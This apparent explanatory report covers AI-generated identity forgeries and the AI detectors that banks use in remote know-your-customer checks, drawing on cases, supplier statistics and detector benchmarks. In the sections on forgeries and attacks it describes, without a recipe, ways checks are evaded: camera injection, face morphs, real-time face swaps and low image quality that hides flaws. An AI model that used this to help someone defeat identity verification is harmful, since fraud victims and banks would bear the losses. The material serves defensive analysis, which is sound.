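# Identity verification when AI makes the forgeries and AI checks for them: correlated failure, cascades and fallbacks

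## How does a remote identity check work, and what makes it tightly coupled?

Identity proofing means establishing for the first time that a person is who they say they are. It used to happen mostly in person, where a clerk could hold the passport, tilt it to the light and look at the applicant's face. Banks, employers and insurers now do much of it over the internet. The applicant sends photographs and video from a phone, and software checks them. The law requires financial firms to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which covers identity and risk, on their customers. The market analyst Juniper Research expects 100.4 billion digital identity checks worldwide in 2026, according to *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026), a press release from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud detection.

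A fraudster can now use AI to generate a passport image, swap the portrait on a real passport or animate a stolen photo of someone's face. These are deepfakes, which are images, video or voice recordings that AI has generated or altered to show a person or event falsely. Firms that check identities also use AI models to detect them. If many firms use similar models, one forgery might get past all of them, and if firms accept each other's approval as evidence, one firm's mistake might spread to others. How likely either is depends a good deal on how a single check works.

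### Opening a bank account by phone

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, divides an identity check into three questions: which single real person the applicant claims to be, whether the evidence is genuine and its content correct, and whether the evidence belongs to the person presenting it. When someone opens a bank account from home, software alone may answer all three.

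She begins by photographing her passport or identity card inside the bank's app, which does not accept stored files. Software checks that the image is sharp and well lit enough, and looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a copy. Under the European Banking Authority's *Final Report and Guidelines on the Use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022), a bank that opens accounts remotely should rule out a photo of a scan displayed on a screen. Neural networks now do much of this checking, because photographing a screen produces interference patterns that a network can learn to recognise.

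Next the software reads the document. Optical character recognition, now largely based on machine learning, turns the printed name, birth date and document number into data. Many documents repeat those details in a machine-readable zone, the lines of letters and chevrons at the foot of a passport page, and NIST requires the software to compare that zone with the printed text. Reading is a weak point. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warn in *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* that poor light, focus or distortion easily causes misreadings, and that attackers may exploit this.

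The software next checks whether the document is authentic. It compares the typeface, character size, layout and visible security features with the specification for that type of document, for which EBA refers banks to PRADO, a European register of genuine documents. It also looks for altered text or a replaced portrait. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) traces how this step changed. Programmers once wrote explicit rules about letter height, line spacing or the fine interlaced patterns in the background. The rules were fast and easy to explain, but they worked poorly against skilled forgers and across the wide variety of documents. Developers have since moved to neural networks that learn from labelled examples. In one design, a first network picks out digitally composited images and a second sorts the rest into genuine, printed and screen-displayed;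 a later version learned from 190,000 images. Developers no longer have to specify what a forgery looks like, but performance depends on how closely the next forgery resembles the training examples.

Raised print, infrared response and microprint are meant for an inspector holding the document. An ordinary video image doesn't capture them, so the software can't check them. This is why ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023) recommends reading the document's chip wherever possible. The chip's data carries the issuing state's digital signature, which software can check cryptographically, without relying on a learned model. However, some European countries restrict who may read the chip. Some passports also hold signed data but don't prove that the chip itself is present, so an attacker who has copied the data once can reuse it.

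The app then asks for a short video of the applicant's face. A neural network compares the face with the portrait from the document and returns a similarity score. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and at most one wrongly refused match in 100 comparisons of the same person. These limits are demanding, but they cover only how accurately the network judges whether two faces belong to the same person. A deepfake of the passport's rightful owner is made to match the portrait, so a good one should pass this comparison.

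A separate liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Some checks ask the person to follow a random instruction, such as turning their head, and compare the response with the request. Others analyse the video without asking for anything. Both kinds rely mostly on machine learning to judge the result. ANSSI and BSI favour random instructions because sudden movement tends to produce visible glitches in a manipulated video.

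Meanwhile the bank compares the name, birth date and document number with the issuer's records, if it can get access to them, or with a credit bureau's. NIST requires a search of death records, and recommends checking whether the phone number has recently moved to another device and whether the handset or applicant appears in earlier fraud reports. Much of this is ordinary database lookup. Machine learning is typically used afterwards, to look for unusual patterns across the results.

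The last step combines the earlier results into a decision to accept the customer, reject them or refer them to a person. Rules on this human fallback vary. If poor evidence leaves doubt, the EBA expects the bank to stop and restart the process or send the customer to a face-to-face check. NIST recommends manual review to catch errors in automated media analysis, as well as "trusted referees", trained staff who can handle cases that do not fit the standard route. From July 2027, EU law will subject automated decisions to "meaningful human intervention", according to *Remote onboarding of new customers*, a summary by the law firm In Principle. Video checks in the EU will also become a fallback for customers who cannot reasonably use an approved electronic identity.

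### The same pattern in hiring and insurance

A hiring screen starts with a CV, perhaps scans of certificates, and a recorded or live video interview. Software may compare the CV with the job description, the face in the video with an identity document, and the employment history with outside records. It produces a ranking or a risk flag, and the employer then advances the candidate, rejects them or has a recruiter look more closely.

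An insurance claim starts with photographs of the damage and a repair invoice or medical bill. Software can estimate the cost from the photographs, compare them with earlier claims to find reused images, and look for signs of editing. A low-risk claim may go straight to payment, while a suspicious one goes to a claims handler. The insurer is checking what happened more than who is claiming, and it often has no official original to compare with a photograph of a dented door.

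### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A missed forgery is one that the check accepts as genuine. A false alarm is a genuine person, document or photograph that the check flags as forged. For automated document checks, NIST caps the rate of each error at 0.1, so a compliant system may accept one forged document in ten and reject one genuine document in ten. The limits for face matching are far stricter.

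The software gives each document a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. Suppose a bank's software scores documents from 0 to 100, and the bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with forged documents. The figures below are invented, but the middle row exactly matches NIST's limits.

| Flag every document scoring above | Missed forgeries, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
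|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2,475 |
| 50 | 10 | 990 |
| 70 | 25 | 198 |

The scores of genuine and forged documents overlap. A worn but genuine licence under a yellow lamp can score as more suspicious than a clean forgery, so no threshold separates all the forgeries from all the genuine documents. Moving the threshold to miss fewer forgeries flags more genuine documents, and vice versa. Reducing both errors takes a detector that better separates the two groups' scores. At a threshold of 50, the software flags 1,080 documents, but only 90 of them, one in twelve, are forged.

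A bank can use two thresholds, accepting scores up to 30, rejecting scores above 70 and referring the rest to staff. In this example, staff receive 2,298 cases, of which 21, fewer than one in a hundred, are forgeries. The system accepts another four forgeries and rejects 198 genuine customers without human review.

### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera something false, such as a mask, a printed document or a face playing on a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images or video into the checking system in place of the camera's output, for example through software that simulates a camera. A deepfake can be used in either attack. In 2023 ANSSI and BSI classed filming a manipulated image on a screen as injection, but their 2025 paper classes the use of screens as presentation.

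The two attacks leave different traces. Printing leaves tiny dots, and a photographed screen leaves interference patterns. An injected image may have neither, and Das and colleagues point out that detectors built to find these traces may therefore miss it. Defenders therefore have to check how the image reached the system as well as the image itself. NIST requires technical controls to confirm that the media came from a real sensor, such as tests for a virtual camera, an emulated device or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. It also acknowledges that live capture and liveness checks together do not stop every case.

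In both kinds of attack, the attacker chooses the room, the lighting and the camera, and can use poor image quality to hide flaws in the forgery. Testing also lags, especially for the document check. As of July 2025, ANSSI and BSI found European standards for testing attacks on the face check but no equivalent for documents.

### Perrow's two ideas

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and then, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), developed a theory of how small failures become large ones. His later summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures, any of which the operators could have handled easily on its own. Together, the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

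Perrow called the first ingredient interactive complexity, meaning that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot readily follow. Its signs are parts placed close together, components that several functions share ("common-mode connections"), interlinked subsystems, few possible substitutions, feedback loops, controls that act on each other, indirect information about the system's state, and limited understanding of the process. A chemical plant that reuses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. Perrow called systems without this complexity, such as assembly lines, linear.

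The other property is tight coupling, which means that a process has so little slack, delay or choice of route that a failure in one step soon reaches the next. Perrow recognised it by steps that cannot wait, an order that cannot change, a single method of reaching the goal, and little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. In a tightly coupled system, the only buffers and substitutes are those someone designed in, whereas people can improvise them in a loosely coupled one. A system can have either property, complexity or tight coupling, without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, because when one component fails others follow, but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take the class and a dean can reverse a bad decision next month.

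The phone check has several marks of tight coupling. Its steps have a largely fixed order, because the face match needs the portrait from the document and the records search needs the text. A misread birth date goes directly into that search. The applicant is waiting, so there is little time to check anything twice, and if the bank has one supplier and few reviewers, there is nowhere else to send her. The check also has some marks of complexity. One video may serve both the face match and the liveness check, and the bank's staff may have only a score from a neural network whose output nobody can fully explain.

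Yet much of this coupling is a design choice. NIST allows a confirmation code sent by text message to stay valid for ten minutes, but one sent by post within the contiguous United States for 21 days. It also allows "continuation codes", which let an applicant leave an online session and finish the process in person. The longer time limit and the option to finish in person both loosen the coupling of a single check, but they slow it down. Whether whole sectors are tightly coupled is harder to judge, and depends on the links between firms.

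Perrow concluded that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents that no amount of effort prevents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this is too pessimistic. They say Perrow was right that redundancy, meaning more than one safeguard for the same purpose, adds complexity, but that he considered no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also simplify a system and decouple its parts, as air traffic control does with separate sectors and generous spacing between aircraft. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Perrow also reports that most systems that began both complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. For identity checks the objection seems right, because a bank can add a delay or a second route far more cheaply than a utility can redesign a reactor.

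### Failing together and failing in turn

Correlated failure means that two or more checks fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose two document checks each miss 10 forgeries in 100. About one forgery in 100 gets past both if their errors are unrelated, but 10 in 100 do if both checks miss the same forgeries.

Identity checks at different institutions can fail together without one failure causing another. For example, two banks that license the same document model can accept the same forged driving licence on the same morning because the model makes the same error at both. When many institutions rely on one model, supplier or underlying component, the arrangement is called a monoculture.

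A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in other steps or institutions, and it doesn't require correlation. Suppose a reviewer at one bank approves a forged licence, giving a fraudster a real account in a false name. The fraudster then applies to a second bank, which uses a different supplier and different models. The EBA lists a first payment from an account in the customer's name at a regulated bank as one way to make a remote check more reliable, and NIST accepts some evidence issued by banks with identity-checking duties. The second bank confirms that the account exists and that the name matches, so its payment check works as designed but makes the fraudster more credible.

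Buying a different model may remove a shared blind spot, but it does nothing about a false account that the next bank trusts. A waiting period or a recheck of the original evidence can stop other banks from relying on that account, but the recheck will not help if it uses the same model that missed the forgery.

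## What can AI forge, and has it got past banks' customer checks?

To open an account in a false name, a fraudster needs a document that looks genuine and a face that matches its portrait. Some checks also involve a voice or a supporting paper, such as a utility bill. AI can now help with all of these, though the results are uneven and different forgeries leave different traces. Some forgeries have passed banks' checks. In June 2026 a Dutch court convicted a man who had opened 47 accounts at one bank using altered pictures of faces. It is much harder to establish how often this happens.

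### Identity documents

General image models draw poor driving licences when given only a written description. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested a range of models, including many open ones that anyone can download and commercial ones such as Nano Banana Pro. Vinogradov used simple prompts and no extra training, to imitate a fraudster with little technical skill, and then examined the images as a document specialist would. The models filled the cards with unreadable pseudo-text and made them look too clean, and several added a bear when the prompt mentioned California.

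The models did better when given a picture of a document. Told to place a clean template on a table or in someone's hand, they kept the layout, colours and general look, but not the fine detail. Security patterns came out smooth and flat, as if redrawn on a computer, and small letters changed shape. Some cards were the wrong size for the hand or table.

Vinogradov also had the models replace the portrait. Many identity cards have a laser-engraved portrait with a distinctive grain, but the generated versions looked like ordinary black-and-white digital photos. Imitations of inkjet portraits lacked the irregular dots that a real printer leaves. Even when Vinogradov restricted the edit to the portrait area, the models altered the rest of the card, flattening background patterns and turning microtext (tiny lettering that forgers struggle to print) into meaningless marks. A forger who tries to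 change only the face may therefore leave evidence elsewhere on the card.

How well AI forges lettering depends heavily on the script. Vinogradov found that inserted text often failed to match the font, size and spacing around it. In a later test of 200 attempts to fill in fields on identity cards, Das and colleagues found correctly formed characters in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese ones and 6% of the Bengali ones. These results are compatible because a correctly formed letter can still be in the wrong font. Misshapen letters no longer help much in spotting English forgeries, though they still appear in most Chinese and Bengali ones.

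Plain plastic cards without holograms or special inks have little fine detail for a model to get wrong, and Das and colleagues consider them especially exposed to forgery. Some image models mark their output with a watermark or hidden data about its origin, but a bank can't count on finding either, because hidden data often disappears when software converts the file.

### How a flawed forgery can pass

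Vinogradov concludes that off-the-shelf image models pose a limited threat to checks that examine material and texture. Yet a July 2026 survey by Das and colleagues collects cases of generated documents passing automated KYC checks. The best known involves OnlyFake, an underground site that sold images of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents, which the survey describes as AI-generated.

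Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each was measuring. Vinogradov looked for flaws under magnification, whereas a bank's software may have only a compressed phone photo taken in poor light, which hides the texture that image models get wrong. Some systems may not check texture at all. Vinogradov takes the successful frauds as a sign that some platforms still judge documents mainly by their general appearance, which image models reproduce well.

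It is also unclear how much of each OnlyFake document was made by AI. The site advertised "neural networks", but Vinogradov suspects, from publicly available samples, that it mostly filled in ready-made templates, perhaps based on real or leaked documents, and used AI for portraits, signatures or backgrounds. There is better evidence that VerifTools, a similar service, worked this way, because its pictures contain traces of standard image-editing software. If OnlyFake did too, the fine patterns in its documents may have come from genuine ones, and its success would be evidence of weak checks more than of strong image models.

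Neither source gives a success rate. Vinogradov presents the images as illustrations and ran no forgeries through a working identity check. The figure of ten thousand sales doesn't show how many documents were accepted, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that the public reports they collected vary in how detailed their evidence is. Two of their other cases didn't involve a bank's software. In Bengaluru in 2025, someone publicly demonstrated that a generative model could produce realistic copies of two widely used Indian identity cards. The same year, the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky reportedly used AI to forge South Korean military identity cards for deceptive emails to defence personnel, so the cards had to convince the recipients rather than pass a KYC check.

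Both findings can be true, because a generated document that would fail an expert's inspection can still open an account if nobody inspects it that closely. It is less clear how long the fine texture will give forgeries away. Vinogradov's results date from January 2026 and describe models used without any adaptation. Vinogradov also warns that other image-processing techniques could hide some of the flaws, so the results apply more to casual forgers than to organised ones.

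### Invented and blended faces

AI can produce a portrait of a person who does not exist. Vinogradov judges the best of these close to indistinguishable from photographs. Weaker ones have overly smooth skin, excessive symmetry or inconsistent lighting. People often notice these flaws because they have looked at faces all their lives, but few know the printing on an identity card as well.

An invented face suits a fraudster who is also inventing the document. The same face can go on the card and in front of the camera, so the two will match, and there is no victim to complain. But no government has issued a document to this person, so a bank that can check the issuer's records should find no record of it, however good the picture is.

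When a fraudster uses a real person's document, the name and number will pass a records search, but the face belongs to someone else. One way around this is a morph, a blended portrait that resembles two people closely enough for face-matching software to accept either. Das and colleagues regard morphs and face swaps as a direct threat to the face comparison.

### Face swaps in live video

A face swap replaces the face in a video with another person's while keeping the original expressions and movements. For a live identity check, the software has to do this instantly, as the applicant turns or blinks on request. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined how many available tools could do this.

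The researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools that people had discussed or advertised on darknet forums, the messaging service Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. They compared the tools on speed, facial movement, lighting and other features, using information from the tools' own websites and documentation. They did not test the tools.

On that basis, five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the result into a live check. Six preserved subtle expressions. Only two had special techniques for blending or poor lighting, and these worked mainly on still or pre-recorded material. Common flaws included a delay after a prompt, flickering edges around the face, and shadows that did not match the room. Video compression often made the seams more visible.

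The Forum considers the risk highest when a tool works in real time, can reach the identity check, and produces convincing expressions and lighting. Only three tools met the first two conditions, so at most three met them all. The report's summary nevertheless states that some tools can already impersonate people in real time well enough to undermine digital KYC, which product descriptions cannot establish. Elsewhere, the report more cautiously describes the tools as having limited ability to get past advanced systems.

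The researchers also looked at eight tools for injection attacks, most of which struggled to keep pace with random instructions. Even a convincing face swap can fail because it reaches the bank half a second late. The Forum judged that the tools could not reliably defeat modern checks that combine random instructions with tests of the device and app.

Three could be too high, because sellers may exaggerate what their tools can do. It could also be too low, because about 11 of the 17 tools were meant for entertainment, parody and social media, and their makers had no reason to advertise an ability to fool a bank. The sample also stops in April 2025. The Forum pointed to newer research systems with better likeness and speed, and in January 2026 it forecast more realistic swaps and more injection attacks within 12 to 15 months. Its count is best read as a description of part of the market in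 early 2025.

### Voices and supporting papers

None of the 17 tools could clone a voice, though three had simpler audio features, such as matching lip movements to a supplied recording. Someone who wanted both a convincing face and a convincing voice would generally need a separate speech program. Using two programs creates another possible giveaway, because the sound may drift out of sync with the lips.

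Voice cloning on its own is older and more mature. Vinogradov describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $243,000, but they only had to deceive an employee, not pass an identity check. The phone-based account opening described earlier has no voice step, so a cloned voice adds little there. It matters more when a bank falls back on a video call or when someone calls to regain access to an existing account.

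Supporting papers such as payslips, utility bills and bank statements may have no hologram, engraved portrait or microtext. They consist mostly of layout and lettering, which image models now handle best, at least in English. Ordinary editing software can also produce a convincing bill without AI. Examining the image more closely is therefore less promising than checking the details against other information, such as whether the employer exists or whether the address matches the other documents. Insurers face a similar difficulty with invoices and photographs of damage.

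### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In the best-documented bank case, prosecutors told an Amsterdam court in March 2026 that a man had opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names (DutchNews.nl, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). The bank asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Prosecutors said he submitted doctored images of his own face to get past the face recognition software.

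Some of the identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who had answered an online advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies when asked. The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that another person had created the images after taking over his computer remotely. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

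The court convicted him on 17 June and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. By then the count had risen to 47 accounts, which he had opened over months, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Criminals used some of them for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. According to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), the court also ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Prosecutors had requested less than half that in March.

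The investigation seems to have continued. Police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere on 28 October on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and money laundering, Omroep Flevoland reports in *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*. The broadcaster does not name the bank but mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which fits the ABN AMRO case. The bank went to the police in May 2025 after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document.

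The bank discovered the fraud after one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, which led it to investigate. DutchNews.nl mentions no deepfake detector flagging the fraud. A more careful fraudster would have avoided this mistake and might have continued for longer.

A search of official records would probably not have exposed the fraud, because the victims were real people and their names and document numbers would have matched. Many of them had sent only copies of their documents, so a reliable test for copies might have stopped some applications at the first step. Reading the passport chip would have been even harder to get around, because a photograph of a passport does not contain the chip's signed data.

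Nobody has published how many applications ABN AMRO turned away, so we can't tell from the 47 successes how often the method worked. Both numbers are available for a Hong Kong case, in which police arrested eight people in April 2025 over a group that had blended members' faces with the photos on 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of the group's 44 bank account applications succeeded, or roughly two in three, according to iProov (2026), which sells face verification. This high rate is weak evidence about the average attempt, because it comes from one group whose method worked well enough to attract the police.

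iProov argues that its kind of verification would have flagged the ABN AMRO selfies. That is a seller's argument about a past case, without a test on the images.

### What officials have reported

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert about deepfakes in November 2024. According to Das and colleagues' summary of that year's warnings from FinCEN and the FBI, criminals were already using generative AI to alter or create identity documents, including driving licences. They used these documents for bank, cheque and loan fraud, and to impersonate people. The warnings are useful confirmation from outside the detection industry that the practice exists, but they don't show how common it is.

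Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, followed with a circular in September 2025. The regulator said deepfakes had already caused financial losses and reputational damage around the world, and Vinogradov cites the circular for several cases in which manipulated documents passed customer checks. The regulator advised banks to inspect holograms, microprinting and colour-changing inks, and to compare the document with trusted records. It said they could also ask for a short video of the document as the customer tilts it. A video can show how a hologram changes as it tilts, which a single still photo cannot, so a forger has to reproduce that change as well as the document's appearance.

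Official totals are less helpful. Das and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related cybercrime in 2025, with losses above $800 million. The category is much broader than forged identities, and the count depends on victims recognising that AI was involved. Someone whose name is on a fraudulent account may not know the account exists, let alone how the fraudster opened it.

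### What suppliers count

Most of the remaining statistics come from companies that sell identity checks or fraud detection. These companies see an enormous number of attempts, but they also have a commercial interest in showing that the threat is growing. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) draws on checks the company processed between September 2024 and September 2025. The World Economic Forum repeats growth figures from iProov and from Jumio, another identity-verification company. LexisNexis Risk Solutions has also published a figure for deepfake documents.

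| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| iProov | Injection attacks | Up 783% in 2024 |
| Jumio | Injection attacks | Up 88% in 2025 |
| Entrust | Injection attacks | Up 40% in a year |
| Entrust | Deepfaked selfies | Up 58% in 2025 |
| Entrust | Deepfakes as a share of biometric fraud attempts | One in five |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | Share of failed identity checks involving a deepfake document | One in 100 |

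The first three rows all describe injection attacks, but the reported increases range from less than one-and-a-half-fold to almost ninefold. Part of the gap may be real, because the periods and customers differ. But the percentages are hard to interpret without starting numbers, because an increase of 783% could take a company from 100 attacks to 883, or from 100,000 to 883,000.

The figures in the last two rows can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. Entrust's one in five is a share of attempted fraud against face checks, while LexisNexis's one in 100 is a share of failed identity checks and concerns documents. Neither figure is the share of all applicants who use deepfakes, since most applicants are presumably genuine and pass.

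Counts of detected attempts are a flawed measure of the threat because they also depend on how well the detector works, and they can move in the opposite direction to the number of forgeries that get through. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 injection attacks on a bank each year. Its detector catches 300 in the first year and, after an upgrade, 600 in the second. The supplier can truthfully report that detected attacks have doubled, although the number of attacks is unchanged and missed forgeries have fallen from 700 to 400. If the forgeries then improve and the detector catches only 400 in the third year, the reported total falls by a third while missed forgeries rise to 600.

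Growth in a supplier's business can have a similar effect, because more customers bring more attempts. Entrust adjusts its data for the mix of clients and industries, which should reduce this distortion. It cautions that its data may not represent the wider market. A count of suspected fraud will include false alarms unless someone confirms each flagged case. In the earlier worked example, only one flagged document in twelve was a forgery.

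Entrust's more detailed results suggest that much of what suppliers catch is fairly crude. Fraudsters put the name "Jon Doe" and the document number A12345678 on multiple forgeries. Physical counterfeits made up 47% of the document fraud Entrust recorded. Digital forgeries made up 35%, up from an average of 29% over 2022–2024. People can also alter documents with ordinary editing software, so the digital share doesn't measure the use of AI.

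All these counts leave out forgeries that nobody detected. Until the mismatched selfie exposed the Amsterdam fraudster, his accounts would have appeared in any such statistics as genuine. To estimate how many forgeries a checker misses, someone has to submit images known to be forged and count how many it accepts.

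## How well do AI checkers catch AI forgeries?

Researchers have run this kind of test on images, videos and identity cards, and the results vary widely. In a July 2026 test on 100 deliberately difficult images, the best commercial service caught 98.7% of the fakes and the worst caught 25.3%. Some detectors that score above 90% on older forgeries do no better than chance on newer ones.

### How developers train a detector

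Developers usually start with a neural network that can already recognise ordinary objects in photographs. They replace its last layer with one that produces a suspicion score, then show the network images labelled real or fake. Whenever the score disagrees with the label, the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring the two closer. Developers set some labelled images aside and stop training when the results on those no longer improve, because by then the network is mostly memorising the training images.

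In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of 759 real and 1,191 fake images from social media. They trained detectors on about 60% of the images and tested them on the rest. Their best detectors classified 81% of the test images correctly. In the collection's original trial, the best commercial detector scored 82% and three open models scored between 61% and 69%. Labelling every image fake would also have scored 61%. One of the open models used the same basic method as Castaneda and colleagues but scored 63%, so better training settings alone raised accuracy by 18 points.

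A detector network is trained on real and fake pictures without being given a rule for what makes one fake, so it learns whatever pattern separates the two groups. Many image generators create a compressed version of a picture and then expand it, which leaves faint traces. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their own company, BitMind, on 21 image generators. It separated real from fake almost perfectly for 18 of them but did much worse on one called Hourglass, which produces pixels directly, without the expansion step. They suspect the detector relies partly on the expansion traces, although it did well on some other generators that don't leave them.

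A detector may also learn a pattern that has nothing to do with forgery. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce, so a detector trained on their output can learn to detect the watermark. When *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) added one such watermark to genuine English speech, a commercial detector's false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 13%.

### Why good scores fade

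Many of these tests report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a detector with an AUROC above 99.8% on current deepfakes. The share it caught fell by more than 30% on deepfakes made with techniques from six months later. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) tried hundreds of training set-ups on a sequence of generators in order of release. Once training stopped, even the best set-up did no better than chance within three steps of the sequence.

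A generator's age does not fully explain the decline. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. Newer ones tended to be harder to detect, but release date had no significant effect on the reliability of the detector's scores after controlling for its performance on each generator. Its scores for face swaps stayed reliable across tools from 2016 to 2023. A detector may therefore cope with a new tool that works much like an old one, but miss forgeries from a new type of generator from the day it is released.

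Training on recent examples improves detection. Miyachi and Uys tested the November 2025 and April 2026 versions of BitMind's detector on recent generators. AUROC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video. The later version had trained on other output from those generators, so the gain is little evidence of how well it would detect fakes from unfamiliar tools. In a separate test, the April version caught 92% of fake images and 80% of fake videos made more than two months after its release. That decline is less steep than the one Richings and colleagues found, but the fakes came from a competition that also supplies BitMind's training data. The test included no genuine media, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate.

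Many published scores come from tests that are easier than the conditions a bank faces. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) points out that benchmarks often hold back some generators from training without considering when each one appeared. A detector may therefore train on a generator from 2024 and be tested on one from 2020, whereas a bank needs it to catch forgeries from generators newer than those it trained on. Compressing, resizing or cropping an image can also remove the traces a detector needs, as *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains.

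### Thirty-six detectors and 100 hard images

Suppliers publish their own accuracy figures, but usually from test sets that nobody else can see. Even *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one supplier's voice detector, says that such figures cannot be compared across companies. A fair comparison requires testing every supplier's detector on the same files under the same rules.

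*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on the same 100 still images, 79 fake and 21 real. It compared five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that accept images, and 24 detectors that anyone can download.

The researchers chose each image to be difficult. The fakes included face swaps on otherwise genuine selfies, stills from generated video, talking avatars, photographs with one small AI edit, and images from unknown tools. Of the 100 images, 78 measured 256 pixels or less on the longer side, which removes much of the fine detail that detectors use. The researchers gave the files neutral names so that no model could get the answer from them, and counted a detector's verdict as "fake" when it put the probability that the image was fake above 50%.

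| Commercial service | Fakes caught | Genuine images cleared | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 85.7% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 90.5% | 85% | 89.0% |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 100% | 49% | 92.3% |
| Hive | 30.4% | 100% | 45% | 90.0% |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 100% | 41% | 70.2% |

The detectors differ less in their ability to tell fakes from genuine images than the number of fakes they caught suggests. TruthScan and Hive caught fewer than half as many fakes as Reality Defender, even though their higher AUROCs mean they ranked fakes above genuine images slightly more reliably. They scored many fakes higher than the genuine images but still below the 50% threshold, so a customer could catch more fakes by lowering it. Sightengine's lower AUROC suggests that it is also worse at telling fakes from genuine images.

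The general-purpose models mostly did worse. Google's Gemini caught 51.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged one genuine image. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 matched TruthScan exactly on both measures. The typical open detector was little better than guessing, although one, DRCT, had a higher AUROC than any of the general-purpose models.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because 79 of the 100 images are fake. A program that labeled every image fake would score 79%, far above TruthScan's 49%, but it would turn away every honest customer. One open detector came close to doing this. It flagged all 79 fakes and 19 of the 21 genuine images, and scored 81%.

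Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which rewards a detector only if it does well on both fakes and genuine images:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of fakes caught, TN the genuine images cleared, FP the genuine images flagged as fake, and FN the fakes missed. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The program that calls everything fake clears no images and misses no fakes, so the numerator is zero and its score is 0 by convention. Reality Defender caught 66 fakes, missed 13, cleared 19 genuine images and flagged 2, for a score of 0.65. Neural Defend scored 0.88 and TruthScan 0.32.

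The test included only 21 genuine images, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely. Reality Defender cleared 19 of them, or 90.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 97%. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine image in ten would still clear all 21 about one time in nine, so the three perfect scores in the table are weak evidence that those services rarely raise false alarms. Reality Defender's interval for detecting fakes is narrower, at roughly 74% to 90%. Both intervals assume that the images were sampled at random, but they weren't.

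The test also ran each detector only once and included just one or two examples of some types of fake. It is good evidence that commercial services behave very differently at a 50% threshold, and that some miss most of the fakes in a hard set. It cannot show which of two similar services is better, or how often any of them would fail on a bank's own applicants. It had no category for fake identity documents.

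### Generated video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) started with 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An AI model described each clip, and seven recent video generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1, made new clips from the descriptions. The three open generators also made versions that began from the first frame of the real clip, much as a fraudster might animate a victim's photo. The 2,420 generated clips are silent and five seconds long.

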